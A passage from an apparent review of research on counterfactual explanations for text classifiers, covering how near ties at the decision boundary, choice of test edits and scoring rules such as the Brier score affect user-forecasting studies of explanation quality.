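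"Slow but long" is a second counterfactual for the original review if the classifier is A, but if it is B, the edit leaves the label unchanged and a program that shows only label-changing edits will never show it. The program could instead show "dull but moving", which B labels negative, but only if it keeps searching after it finds the first counterfactual. This is a good argument for showing varied counterfactuals and for including some edits that leave the label unchanged, as Wu and colleagues did.

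A real user would need more examples, because she would not know that all other words have zero weight. The classifier might label "slow but long" positive only because it gives "long" a positive weight. If it also labeled "slow but French" and "slow but recent" positive, she would have better evidence that a review containing "slow" doesn't need the word "moving" to get a positive label.

*Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (2023) proposes explaining several cases with the same change, so that people can form one explanation and apply it to similar cases. Its main finding, from a user study, is that these groups help people learn more about how the system works. In the film example, repeating the substitution would show that replacing "moving" with "dull" has an effect in more than one sentence, but not which of the two words is responsible.

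Researchers have also tried to measure the value of a varied set of examples without human participants. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2019) builds a second model from the displayed examples and checks how well it reproduces the classifier's decision boundary. This can show whether the set contains enough information for a particular learning program, but a person may make different assumptions about unseen inputs. The paper stresses that people must ultimately evaluate the examples.

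### Stating how far an example applies

The provider can state where the counterfactual holds, so that users don't have to work out a rule from examples. Günther and colleagues propose explanation cards for this purpose. Their sample card is for a decision tree trained on German credit data. The tree rejects an applicant who has no savings, and the advice on the card is to save 100 marks.

According to the card, any amount above 100 marks will also work, and the applicant's housing and other credits make no difference. But the advice may fail if she changes jobs or has more dependants, and it is guaranteed only if she does not open a checking account. Few people would guess that last condition from the counterfactual alone. According to the card, the same advice also applies to similar applicants under 26.5 years old with no checking account and less than 100 marks in savings.

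Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual is informative if and only if it comes with a region of stability around either the counterfactual or the original input. Even a tiny region is enough, so the card has to show the region's size for the user to judge whether it is useful.

They compare these regions to the rules that the Anchor method produces. In the 2025 paper, Günther and colleagues show that a rule with no exceptions is informative even about decision trees of unlimited depth, but one with exceptions is not. The Anchor rules that Hase and Bansal tested allowed exceptions.

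For a short text, a program could find the limits by testing every candidate word. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, it would run the classifier on 10,000 versions of "slow but ...". It would find that every final word except "moving" makes the review negative for classifier A, and that only "dull" does for classifier B. From either result, a user could predict the label of "slow but long" and of thousands of other texts.

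A real classifier would probably produce something messier, such as a negative label for 3,100 of the 10,000 words. The statement would also apply only to the last word of this review. Testing every combination of words in two positions would take 100 million runs.

Users would usually also have to trust the provider's statement. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) study how an outside auditor, or a group of users who pool their information, could check a provider's explanations for consistency. They prove upper and lower bounds on the number of queries needed.

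### Whether the extra information helps people

The best evidence that stated limits help comes from loan decisions. In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) showed 252 online participants decisions by a random forest that used four features, including income and loan length. Some participants saw a single counterfactual application with an exact value for each feature. Others saw a range for each feature, and the method guaranteed that any application within all the ranges would be approved.

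All participants then answered 12 questions about what would reverse a decision. Those who saw ranges answered significantly more accurately and confidently. The format of the explanation (numbers, sentences or pictures) made no significant difference to understanding. Participants' ratings of their own understanding predicted their accuracy, unlike the ratings in Hase and Bansal's experiment.

Every participant saw some kind of counterfactual, so the experiment doesn't show how either kind compares with no explanation. The ranges may have helped because participants could sometimes answer by checking whether an application fell within them. That is an advantage of ranges, but it doesn't show that people learned to predict decisions outside them.

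Some evidence also supports showing several examples. VanNostrand and colleagues describe an earlier loan experiment by Bove and colleagues in which people who saw several counterfactuals understood the system better than people who saw one, and also felt that they understood it better.

Upadhyay and colleagues found a more mixed result when people had to act on the examples. Their participants played career counsellors for students whose internship applications had failed, and chose courses for the students to take before reapplying. Some participants saw counterfactuals, while others saw reason codes, lists of the features that most affected the decision.

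Participants' plans succeeded about as often with one counterfactual as with reason codes, and more often with two. But when the recommended courses did not fit the timetable well, students were accepted later if their counsellor had seen either one or two counterfactuals. Most participants who saw counterfactuals focused more on getting the student accepted than on how soon. They may have treated the examples as plans to follow, without considering what else the system would accept.

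None of these experiments asked people to predict a text classifier's labels. With text, seeing more outputs was not enough for Arora and colleagues' participants to make such predictions. Many of the edits they tried may have done little to help them tell one possible rule from another.

A program could choose examples that help a user predict the classifier's output on other inputs, but it would need to know which rules the user is considering. *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) argues that providers often don't know what users need, and that several different explanations are more likely to meet that need than one. The same applies when users need to predict outputs. For example, a user who thinks the classifier penalises short reviews will learn nothing about that idea from "slow but long", because it has the same number of words as the original.

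## When two labels have nearly equal probability

A program that looks for the smallest label-changing edit tends to stop soon after the label changes, so the two labels often have nearly equal probability in the text it returns. Another slight edit can change the label back. A user who expects similar texts to get the new label will be wrong about some of them, even though the explanation is valid and minimal. Near ties also affect tests of explanations, because someone who understands a classifier well but imperfectly can do little better than guess on such texts.

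### Why the smallest edit often ends in a near tie

When inputs are numbers that can vary smoothly, the nearest counterfactual lies at the decision boundary, where the two classes have equal probability. *Generalizability vs. Counterfactual Explainability Trade-Off* (2025) defines an input's geometric margin as its distance from this boundary. Any change smaller than the margin leaves the label the same, so no counterfactual can be closer.

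Some methods also favor realistic inputs, which can push the counterfactual further into the new class. *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (2023) points out that these methods ignore the probability of that class, so they may still return inputs where that probability is about one half.

Words are discrete, so a single replacement may move a text far past the boundary between two labels. A program that measures closeness by counting replaced words scores that replacement the same as one that barely crosses the boundary. HotFlip first tries the replacements with the largest estimated effect on the output, so it will often overshoot. Among equally short edits, Hase and Bansal's program chose the one that changed the classifier's internal representation least, which probably favours edits that leave the two labels nearly tied.

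Longer edits can overshoot the boundary between labels by less. If a program replaces one word at a time and stops when the label changes, it overshoots by at most the distance the last replacement moved the text.

An invented classifier shows both outcomes. It adds up a fixed weight for each word to get a score $z$, with an intercept of zero, and converts the score into the probability of a positive label:

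$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The weights are −0.9 for "slow", +1.4 for "great", +0.8 for "good", −1.3 for "poor" and +0.15 for "too". The label is positive when $p$ is above 0.5, which happens when $z$ is above zero.

| Text | Score $z$ | Probability of "positive" | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "slow, great" | +0.50 | 0.62 | positive |
| "slow, good" | −0.10 | 0.475 | negative |
| "slow, good too" | +0.05 | 0.512 | positive |
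| "slow, poor" | −2.20 | 0.10 | negative |
| "slow, poor too" | −2.05 | 0.11 | negative |

"Slow, good" and "slow, poor" are both valid counterfactuals for "slow, great", and each replaces one word. But a user who has seen "slow, good" labelled negative will probably expect "slow, good too" to be negative as well, and she will be wrong. If the program had shown her "slow, poor" instead, the same reasoning would have led her to predict correctly that "slow, poor too" is negative.

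She can still learn more from the near tie than from the clear case. If she sees only the label of "slow, good", she can work out only that "good" does not make up for "slow". If she also sees the probability, 0.475, she learns that it very nearly does. The probability of "slow, poor" is just as precise, but it gives her no information about "good", and most people would expect a negative label for a slow, poor film without an explanation.

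### What near ties do to a forecasting test

How much near ties hurt forecasts depends on how precisely users can estimate the score. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a user's estimates of $z$ are right on average, with normally distributed errors of standard deviation $\sigma$. She forecasts "positive" whenever her estimate is above zero. Her chance of being right is then

$$\Phi\left(\frac{|z|}{\sigma}\right)$$

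where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. The table compares a user whose errors have a standard deviation of 1 with one whose errors are half as large, perhaps because she has seen a good explanation.

| Distance of $z$ from zero | Probability of the classifier's label | Correct forecasts, $\sigma = 1$ | Correct forecasts, $\sigma = 0.5$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
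| 0.1 | 0.525 | 54% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 69% | 84% |
| 1.0 | 0.73 | 84% | 98% |
| 2.2 | 0.90 | 99% | almost 100% |

Halving the error is a large improvement in understanding. It raises accuracy by 15 points when the score is 0.5 from zero, but by 4 points on the near tie and about 1 point on the clearest text, where the user was already almost always right. A test with mostly near ties and obvious cases could fail to show that an explanation is useful.

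Most tests mix near ties with clearer items. Suppose that 30% of the items are near ties, and that users forecast 54% of these and 80% of the rest correctly. Their overall accuracy is then about 72%. If an explanation adds 5 points on the clearer items and nothing on the near ties, overall accuracy rises by only 3.5 points. Researchers would need about twice as many forecasts to detect a 3.5-point gain as reliably as a 5-point gain.

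Near ties reduce the measured benefit in this way, but a large benefit would still be noticeable. With the same mixture, a gain of 20 points on clear items would raise overall accuracy by 14 points. Even with the near ties removed, Hase and Bansal's experiment would have been too small to detect a gain of 5 points.

An explanation could also make forecasts of near ties worse, as the "slow, good" example does. If accuracy on the near ties fell from 54% to 44%, that would lower overall accuracy by 3 points and leave a net gain of half a point. The explanation would have helped on most items and misled people on the near ties, but researchers who looked only at the average would conclude that it had no effect.

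### Small margins, sampled answers and disputed texts

"Slow, good" is ambiguous only because its two labels have nearly equal probability. The classifier computes a probability of 0.475 for the positive label every time, so it always labels the text negative. Someone who knew the weights could predict the label with certainty.

A language model used as a classifier may sample its answer at random from the probabilities it computes. If it answered "positive" to "slow, good" 47.5% of the time, nobody could correctly predict more than 52.5% of its answers to that text on average, however well they understood the model. Some errors would be due to chance, and no explanation could remove them.

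People might also disagree about whether "slow, good" is a positive review. This does not imply a small margin between the two labels' probabilities, because a classifier can assign one label a probability near 1 even when readers disagree.

Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, distinguish two reasons why a classifier may be uncertain. Aleatoric uncertainty is high where examples of different classes are mixed together in the data. Epistemic uncertainty is high where the classifier has seen few examples of any class. Zhu and colleagues recommend counterfactuals for inputs in mixed regions and feature attribution where the classes are well separated. Where data are scarce, they would withhold both and tell the user that the classifier lacks training.

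They support this advice with results from ten tabular datasets, using the nearest training example of a different class as the counterfactual. Aleatoric uncertainty, measured from the labels of neighbouring examples, correlated negatively with distance to the counterfactual (−0.45 to −0.89), so counterfactuals were closer where the classes mixed. This correlation is partly built into the measure, since an input with neighbours of both classes must have an example of the other class nearby. When uncertainty was measured with a random forest instead, the correlations ranged from −0.69 to +0.30.

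The advice makes sense for a person who wants a small change that would reverse a decision, but it carries a risk for someone trying to predict the classifier's labels. Zhu and colleagues expect small changes to alter the prediction more easily in mixed regions, so a user shown a counterfactual there has less reason to assume that similar inputs will get the same label.

### How wide the unstable region is

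A language model's answers could in principle vary so much that it had no stable decision boundary. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Llama 3.3 70B. The model predicted whether a US resident in 2018 earned more than $50,000, given only the person's age and education. The 80 ages and 24 levels of education make 1,920 combinations, few enough to map the whole boundary.

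Mayne and colleagues had another model write 50 versions of the question and recorded Llama's answers to each. They set the sampling temperature to 1.0, which makes answers more variable than the temperature of zero in their main experiment. The answers were stable except in a narrow band around the boundary.

They used this result to check whether a moving boundary could explain the model's failures. In the main experiment, the model had often proposed a change to a person's details that did not change its own answer. If the boundary moved with the wording, some of those proposals might have worked under a slightly different wording. But 91.4% of them failed under all 50 wordings tested. Instability can therefore explain at most 8.6% of the failures, and probably fewer, since that 8.6% includes every proposal that succeeded under even one wording.

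This is good evidence that near ties do not make a language model unpredictable everywhere, although it covers only one model and a task with two ordered features. The wording and the random sampling varied together, so the experiment does not separate their effects. A narrow band may also matter more for explanations than its size suggests, because a search for minimal edits moves toward it, and test inputs made by lightly editing the results would often fall in it too.

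The boundary can also move when developers retrain a classifier. In *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) kept language models such as BERT fixed and retrained only the final layer, which turns an embedding into a label. Each film review therefore always had the same embedding. A search program then moved each embedding towards the other label, within a limited distance, and stopped if the label changed.

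Retraining BERT's final layer from different random starting points left its accuracy on IMDb film reviews the same to two decimal places, but the share of reviews whose label the counterfactual search could change varied by 33 percentage points. For two other language models, that share varied by 19 and 10 points, while accuracy varied by about one point. A counterfactual from one version of a classifier may therefore fail on another version that is equally accurate, so a user who learned from the first version's explanations could predict the second version's labels poorly.

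Some of the 33 points might not come from the boundary, though. The search raised the new label's raw score and ignored the old label's. Adding the same set of numbers to both labels' weights would leave every predicted label unchanged but change the search's direction. Different starting points could produce such differences in the weights, which might explain some of the variation.

Gemou and colleagues also asked what predicts whether a search will succeed. They estimated each embedding's distance to the boundary as

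$$d \approx \frac{|g|}{\lVert \nabla g \rVert + \varepsilon}$$

where $g$ is the gap between the raw scores of the two leading labels, $\nabla g$ measures how fast the gap changes as the embedding moves, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Searches succeeded less often when this distance was larger. The predictions improved when Gemou and colleagues added the distance to nearby examples with the target label, which they call local data support.

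Some searches crossed the boundary but ended in a region with few real examples of the new label. These results are valid counterfactuals, but they don't resemble the inputs the classifier normally handles. The search also produced changed embeddings, which may not correspond to any readable sentence. The study had no human participants, so it shows where label changes are easy to find but not whether people would learn from them.

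### Why the same margin can mean different things

If a near tie is defined as a margin below 0.2, rescaling the classifier's scores can make a text a near tie without changing any label. "Slow, great" has probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38, so its margin is 0.24 and it is not a near tie. If the developer divides every score by 5, the score of "slow, great" falls from 0.5 to 0.1, its probability from 0.62 to 0.525, and its margin to 0.05. It now counts as a near tie, but every text keeps its label because dividing a score by 5 never changes its sign.

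Developers rescale scores like this to calibrate a classifier, which means making its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, among all the texts to which a calibrated classifier gives a label with probability 0.8, that label should match the gold label 80% of the time. Many classifiers are overconfident, and dividing their scores by a suitable number is a common way to correct this.

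If a classifier is calibrated, the margin indicates how often the label is correct, but not how large an edit a user would need to change the label or how well she will predict it. If the developer divides the scores by 5 and the user's errors shrink by the same factor, $|z|/\sigma$ stays the same and so does her accuracy.

Two measures avoid the problem of scale. Gemou and colleagues' distance hardly changes when every score is divided by 5, because the gap and its rate of change shrink together. With two labels, researchers could also rank texts by margin and treat the lowest tenth as near ties, since dividing the scores doesn't change the ranking.

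Even a measure with a fixed scale can mislead. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (2022) shows that inputs equally far from the boundary can differ in how easily ordinary variation moves them across it. How easily they cross depends on the shape of the boundary nearby and on which changes are likely.

The invented classifier has the same property. A review of ten words that each have a weight of +0.05 scores 0.5, the same as "slow, great". Deleting any one of the ten words leaves a score of 0.45 and a positive label, whereas deleting "great" from "slow, great" leaves −0.9 and a negative label. A large margin doesn't guarantee a stable label either, as the change from "friend" to "woman" showed in the Polyjuice example.

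### What human studies show about close cases

A brief search found no human study that reports forecasting accuracy by margin or excludes near ties from the test, so the share of users' errors that near ties cause appears to be unmeasured. The 30% figure in the illustration above could be far too high or too low for any real test.

The way researchers choose test items may raise that share. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* tests simulators on groups of three labels that the classifiers often confuse, taken from 28 occupations in one dataset and 28 emotions in another. Each complete set has 40 items, half of which the classifier gets wrong. Hase and Bansal's original reviews were also half misclassified. Classifiers usually have smaller margins on texts they get wrong, so both tests probably contain more near ties than an ordinary sample would.

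An experiment with images comes closest to providing the missing breakdown. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, asked 149 people to predict whether a classifier would label each of 60 photographs as related to baseball. After the first 20 photographs, one group also saw four neighbours of each picture, chosen for having similar features in the classifier. On the last 20, this group averaged 14.3 correct predictions, against 12.8 for the group without neighbours. Someone who assumed the classifier was always right would have scored 14.

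People gained more from a photograph's neighbours when most of those neighbours belonged to the class that the classifier would choose, and did worse when few did. This fits the idea that examples help least where the classes mix. But mixed neighbours are only a rough sign of a near tie, because a classifier can also be confidently wrong about a photograph surrounded by examples of the other class. Glasgow and colleagues deliberately chose many photographs with neighbours of a different class.

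In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020), 64 participants predicted whether a classifier would detect a cat or a horse in 14 pictures, after studying 12 similar examples for each. Half of the participants saw the classifier's scores for the examples, with the threshold for each kind of object marked, so they had the numbers needed to recognise close cases. Heat maps of the influential parts of the examples, also shown to half of the participants, raised accuracy from 55.1% to 60.7%. Splitting the results by distance from the threshold would help show whether people failed mainly on close cases, but 14 pictures are too few for a reliable split.

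### Counterfactuals that explain confidence

Le, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals*, studied counterfactuals that explain the margin. These edits make the classifier more or less confident without changing the label.

In one example, the classifier predicts that a 63-year-old service worker earns less than $50,000, with a margin of 57.8%. The margin would be 42.1% if he worked in a skilled speciality and 30.1% if he were a manager. The label is the same in all three cases, so an ordinary counterfactual would leave out these changes, although they show which way each occupation shifts the prediction.

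Le and colleagues recruited 180 people for two tasks, one about income and one about employees leaving their jobs. For each of ten questions, participants chose which of three people the classifier would label most confidently. One group saw counterfactual examples in a table, another saw graphs of how the margin changed with a single feature, and a control group saw no explanations. Both kinds of explanation significantly improved answers in both tasks, and there was no significant difference between tables and graphs.

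People can evidently use information about margins, but the experiment does not show that they need counterfactuals to do so. The control group saw only the labels, so an ordinary list of cases with their margins might have helped as much. The classifier also added up fixed weights, so if being a service worker gave the highest margin in the explanation, it also gave the highest margin in a question where only occupation differed and the label was the same. When participants used the table to answer such questions correctly, about nine in ten of their written reasons mentioned matching the examples and did not mention a general trend.

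In one question about income, managers had a margin of 93% and people in skilled specialities had a margin of 91%. Five participants using the table chose wrongly because the difference was so small, even though the relevant numbers were on the screen.

Others were unsure whether an example applied to a different person. Two participants reasoned from the nearest example and missed the rule behind it. One had seen how daily pay affected the margin for a sales representative but would not apply the trend to a laboratory technician, although it held for both. The other had seen that a daily rate of 400 gave the highest margin in the example. Asked about rates of 200, 201 and 247, this participant chose 247 because it was closest to 400, but lower rates made the classifier more confident.

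A user who learns that managers have smaller margins has good reason to expect a further change to alter a manager's label first. But Le and colleagues did not ask participants to predict labels, so their result does not show that explaining confidence would improve such predictions.

### Showing probabilities or requiring a clear change

The simplest remedy for near ties is to show the probability beside each label. A user who sees that "slow, good" has a 0.525 probability of being negative and 0.475 of being positive can tell that "slow, good too" might be positive. But Hase and Bansal's Decision Boundary explanations displayed similar information and did not detectably improve forecasts, and Arora and colleagues' participants forecast poorly although they saw the classifier's confidence after every edit. Neither experiment had a group that saw the same explanations without the numbers,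 so the numbers may have helped a little, but they clearly did not make the classifiers easy to forecast.

A provider could instead raise the confidence threshold that Gilo and Markovitch's program uses. If the new label must have a probability of at least 0.7, "slow, good" fails and "slow, poor" passes with 0.90. The result again depends on the scale of the scores. After the developer divides them by 5, the negative label for "slow, poor" has a probability of only 0.61, so the rule rejects it too.

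*Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization* (2023) takes a different route, which for text would mean testing the edits themselves. It looks for the closest input that keeps the new label under every change in a chosen set:

$$\min_{x}\ d(x, \hat{x}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x + s) \geq \tau \ \text{ for all } s \in S$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the original input, $h$ is the probability of the new label, $\tau$ is the threshold for giving that label, and $S$ is the set of changes. The method is for numerical inputs, but a program for text could define $S$ as a list of minor edits, such as adding "too" or "quite". "Slow, good" would fail this test and "slow, poor" would pass it, whether or not the developer had rescaled the scores. The program would have to run the classifier on the text after each listed edit, and the guarantee would cover only those edits.

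Both rules have a drawback. Allowing for larger changes makes a counterfactual more robust but can move it further from the original and, for text, make the explanation more obvious. "Poor" is a safer example than "good" mainly because it is a much more negative word, and a user could have guessed its effect. A provider could show both, describing "slow, good" as barely negative and "slow, poor" as clearly negative. The pair would show roughly where the boundary lies and give the user one example she can safely apply to slightly different texts.

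Researchers can record the classifier's probability for each item and report accuracy separately for small, medium and large margins, which is easier than leaving near ties out of their tests. This would show whether an explanation helps on clear items and misleads people on close ones. The only extra step would be saving a number that the classifier already computes.

### Asking for probabilities instead of labels

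A label forecast cannot express doubt. Someone who thinks "slow, good too" is a toss-up has to choose a side, and she gets the same mark as someone who was certain. If participants give a probability instead, researchers can score it with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

$$B = (q - y)^2$$

A forecast is scored as $(q - y)^2$, where $q$ is the forecast probability of a positive label and $y$ is 1 if the classifier's label is positive and 0 if it is negative. Lower scores are better. The classifier labels "slow, good too" positive, so a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25, while a confident forecast of 0.1 scores 0.81.

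Scoring users' probabilities can reveal learning that accuracy does not measure. In the illustrative test with 30% near ties, a user might always give her preferred label a probability of 0.8. If she is right on 80% of the clear items and 54% of the near ties, her accuracy is 72% and her average Brier score is 0.207. If an explanation then teaches her to recognise the near ties, and she lowers her probability to 0.54 on those items without changing which label she prefers, her accuracy stays at 72% but her Brier score improves to 0.187.

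For a language model that samples its answers, the expected score separates chance from misunderstanding. If the model answers "positive" with probability $p$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[B] = p(1 - p) + (q - p)^2$$

The user cannot reduce the $p(1-p)$ term, which is about 0.25 for a near tie, but an explanation should help her reduce the squared difference between her forecast and the model's actual probability. If the classifier always gives the same text the same label, a forecast of 0.5 on a near tie gets a worse Brier score than a certain forecast of the correct label.

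Researchers could also compare $q$ directly with the classifier's probability. A user who said 0.5 for "slow, good too" would be almost exactly right, because the classifier's probability is 0.512. But this measures whether she can forecast the probability, which depends on the scale of the scores. A forecast of 0.10 for "slow, poor" would be accurate before the developer divided the scores by 5 but not afterwards, when the probability would be 0.39.

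Le and colleagues used a simpler way to reward participants for recognising when they were unsure. Participants gained one point for a correct answer, lost two for a wrong one, and scored zero if they said they did not have enough information. Answering therefore raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above two thirds. On a near tie, a participant with a 54% chance of being right would lose 0.38 points on average by answering, so she should abstain. The disadvantage is that the total score depends on both knowledge and caution, so a timid participant can score lower than a bolder one who knows just as much.

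Probability forecasts are useful only if people have some sense of when they are likely to be wrong. Glasgow and colleagues' participants had only a weak sense of this. They rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and higher ratings went with more accurate forecasts, but for someone with a 70% chance of being right, one more point of confidence corresponded to a chance of about 72%.

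## How the test items and the predictor shape the result

Researchers testing an explanation must choose the edits, whether forecasters may decline to answer, and who makes the forecasts. These choices can affect the measured benefit more than the explanation does. In a 2026 experiment, a language model's explanations of its own answers improved people's forecasts by 2 percentage points and another language model's forecasts by about 30. The experiments that vary these choices mostly test other kinds of explanation, so they can't show whether counterfactual pairs help. They do show how much a result about such pairs could depend on the test.

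### Which edits the test contains

Pingjun Hong and Benjamin Roth ran that experiment for *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026). The task is answering yes/no questions, not conventional text classification. The questions, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", come from StrategyQA and require some background knowledge and reasoning. A language model answers a question and gives its reasons, either step by step before the answer or as a justification after it. The forecaster sees the question and answer, then predicts how the model will answer an edited version of the question, first without the model's reasons and then with them.

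Hong and Roth compared two ways of making the edited questions. In the first, they showed GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama 3.3 a question and its answer, and asked for a follow-up question whose answer the model could confidently guess. In the second, they made four kinds of edit based on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation (be informative, truthful, relevant and clear). For example, "Do all birds fly?" might become "Do some birds fly?"

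Twenty-eight volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to seven edited versions of each of 50 questions. They had to choose yes or no every time. Each type of edit received 100 predictions in each round.

| Type of edit | Correct without explanations | Correct with explanations | Change (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follow-up by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | −2 |
| Follow-up by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | +1 |
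| Follow-up by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% | 0 |
| Different assumption | 36% | 40% | +4 |
| Added facts | 76% | 82% | +6 |
| Different key term | 76% | 80% | +4 |
| Stronger or weaker wording | 82% | 84% | +2 |
| All | 61.4% | 63.4% | +2.0 |

If Hong and Roth had used only the model-written follow-ups, they would have found no benefit (53.3% correct without explanations and 53.0% with them). With only the other four types, accuracy would have risen from 67.5% to 71.5%. Both results are imprecise. The largest gain in the table is six extra correct answers, and chance could easily produce the difference between the two groups of edits. The overall gain is about 15 answers in 700, and Hong and Roth report no significance test for it.

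The differences in the first column are much too large to be due to chance. One reason is that some types of edit change the model's answer more often than others. Across the full set of edited questions, the answer changed for 35% of those with added facts, about 40% of those with a different key term or strength of wording, and roughly half of the others. Someone who always predicted no change would therefore score 60% to 65% on the first three types and about 50% on the rest. Hase and Bansal avoid this problem by using balanced edits, whereas Wu and colleagues use surprising edits, which lower accuracy by design. Some types of edit can also produce more near ties than others.

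People did worse than a coin toss on edits that changed an assumption. In one example, GPT-4 had answered no when asked whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. The edit added the condition that the Oscars had the size, shape and weight of ordinary pins. GPT-4's explanation had mentioned shape and weight, but also that bowling would damage the Oscars and that people make them for a different purpose. The edit removed only some of these reasons, so a participant could not tell whether the rest were enough for GPT-4 to answer no again. Hase and Bansal's participants had the same difficulty when a counterfactual replaced several words at once.

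The instructions may have made this harder, because they listed "opposite conditions, opposite answer" as a typical way to reason. But someone who always expected the answer to change would have scored about 53% on the full set of these edits. The 36% remains partly unexplained unless the 50 questions in the human test were unusual.

Explanations also raised participants' average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, although their accuracy barely changed. Hong and Roth describe cases where a participant gave up a correct prediction because of a convincing detail that did not determine the model's answer.

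Language models gained far more from the explanations than people did. GPT-3.5 Turbo's predictions improved by about 30 points on average and GPT-4.1's by about 15. The two models also benefited on different types of edit. When GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning accompanied questions with added facts, GPT-3.5 Turbo gained 21.5 points and GPT-4.1 only 1.0, because GPT-4.1 was already right 82% of the time without help. People gained most on this type of edit, which researchers would probably have dropped if they had used GPT-4.1 to choose their edits.

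### When forecasters may decline to answer

Part of the gap between human participants and simulators comes from the scoring. The participants had to answer, but the simulators could reply that they could not guess, which Hong and Roth counted as wrong. The table shows the effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo when it used GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions that GPT-4 had written.

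| Measure | Without explanations | With explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions answered | 56.6% | 91.4% |
| Correct among those answered | 84.3% | 88.2% |
| Correct among all questions | 47.6% | 80.7% |

With explanations, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on all questions rose by 33 points, but its accuracy on the questions it answered rose by only 4, so most of the improvement came from answering more often. If it had guessed at random whenever it declined to answer, it would have scored about 69% without explanations and 85% with them, a gain of 16 points. Counting declined questions as wrong therefore accounts for about half of the 33 points. The remaining 16 points are still much larger than any gain in the human experiment.

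*Do Models Explain Themselves?*, which Hong and Roth took as their starting point, treats declining to predict as a valid response, because an explanation can't be expected to settle every question. If a model explains an answer with "Omnivores can use chopsticks", a reader can infer that it would answer yes to "Can pigs use chopsticks?" If its explanation is "Omnivores can eat meat", the reader can't infer the model's answer to that question and marks it "unsimulatable".

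Let $C$ be a set of test questions and $C^*$ the subset for which the forecaster can infer an answer. Write $h(x')$ for the inferred answer to question $x'$ and $f(x')$ for the model's actual answer. Simulation precision is the share of inferred answers that turn out to be right:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|} \sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbb{1}\big(h(x') = f(x')\big)$$

Simulation generality measures how varied those questions are:

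$$\text{generality} = 1 - \frac{1}{|C^*|(|C^*| - 1)} \sum_{\substack{x', x'' \in C^* \\ x' \neq x''}} \alpha(x', x'')$$

Here $\alpha$ is the similarity between two questions, which the researchers computed from shared words and phrases or from embeddings. An explanation that covers only near-copies of one question has low generality.

Neither measure gives the share of questions an explanation covers. An explanation that covers two unrelated questions with a similarity of 0.1 has a generality of 0.9, while one that covers eight questions about birds with an average similarity of 0.6 has a generality of only 0.4. The researchers had language models write new questions for each explanation, so different explanations were tested on different questions. The goal was to write questions that the explanation would cover, but forecasters could infer an answer to only 53% to 59% of the StrategyQA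 questions that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote.

The same predictions can produce very different scores, depending on how researchers treat the questions an explanation doesn't cover. Suppose an explanation covers 60 of 100 questions, and 80% of the answers people infer from it are right. Precision, which counts only those 60 answers, is 80%. If the researchers count every declined question as wrong, the score is 48%. If they require an answer and people guess at random between two labels on the other 40, the expected score is 68%.

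Forced answers make it easy to compare results with and without explanations, but they can hide the fact that an explanation misleads people. An explanation that leads people to the right answer on half the questions and the wrong one on the other half scores 50%, the same as an uninformative one. Precision is better at detecting misleading explanations. In one example, GPT-4's explanation was that bacon sandwiches are hard to get in Casablanca because people there seldom eat pork. A user would infer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 gave the opposite answer. Average precision on two-way choices was about 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so about one confident inference in five was wrong.

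To check the measure, the researchers made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, on questions it normally answered correctly. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. The measure can evidently detect very bad explanations, but this does not show that it can distinguish between two reasonable ones.

People also disagree about what an explanation covers. One model explained that a monkey would not outlive a human by comparing their average lifespans. Some annotators thought this was enough to predict its answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?", because the model would presumably compare lifespans again. Others said the explanation gave no lifespan for turtles or sharks. The researchers therefore asked annotators to judge whether the explanation logically implied an answer, using common knowledge if needed. Agreement was still only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 1 is perfect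 agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. On a second task, choosing the better of two replies to a post, kappa was 0.27.

This scheme suits explanations that state a rule, such as "all birds can fly", but not counterfactual pairs, because the two labels in a pair do not logically imply a label for any third text. A strict annotator would mark every edited test input unsimulatable, leaving $C^*$ empty and precision undefined. A lenient annotator would accept the usual assumptions about similar texts, so the score would depend largely on which assumptions they made.

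### Edited texts without a clear label

Edited texts often make it difficult for a forecaster to fall back on her own reading when the explanation doesn't help. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 90 native English speakers to label edited news stories, film reviews and pairs of sentences. Five language models had written the edits, using two prompting methods meant to change each text's correct label. For each combination of model and method, people labelled the edited versions of 45 texts from each of the three datasets. At least two people labelled each edited text, and their agreement was again moderate (kappa 0.55).

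People gave edited film reviews a different label from the original's gold label in 42% to 73% of cases, depending on the language model and method. Many edits meant to turn praise into criticism, or the reverse, therefore failed to do so for readers. The range was 62% to 87% for news stories. For pairs of sentences, the figure was always 100%, which is surprising given how often annotators disagreed. Wang and colleagues suspect that words inserted into the sentences strongly influenced people's choices.

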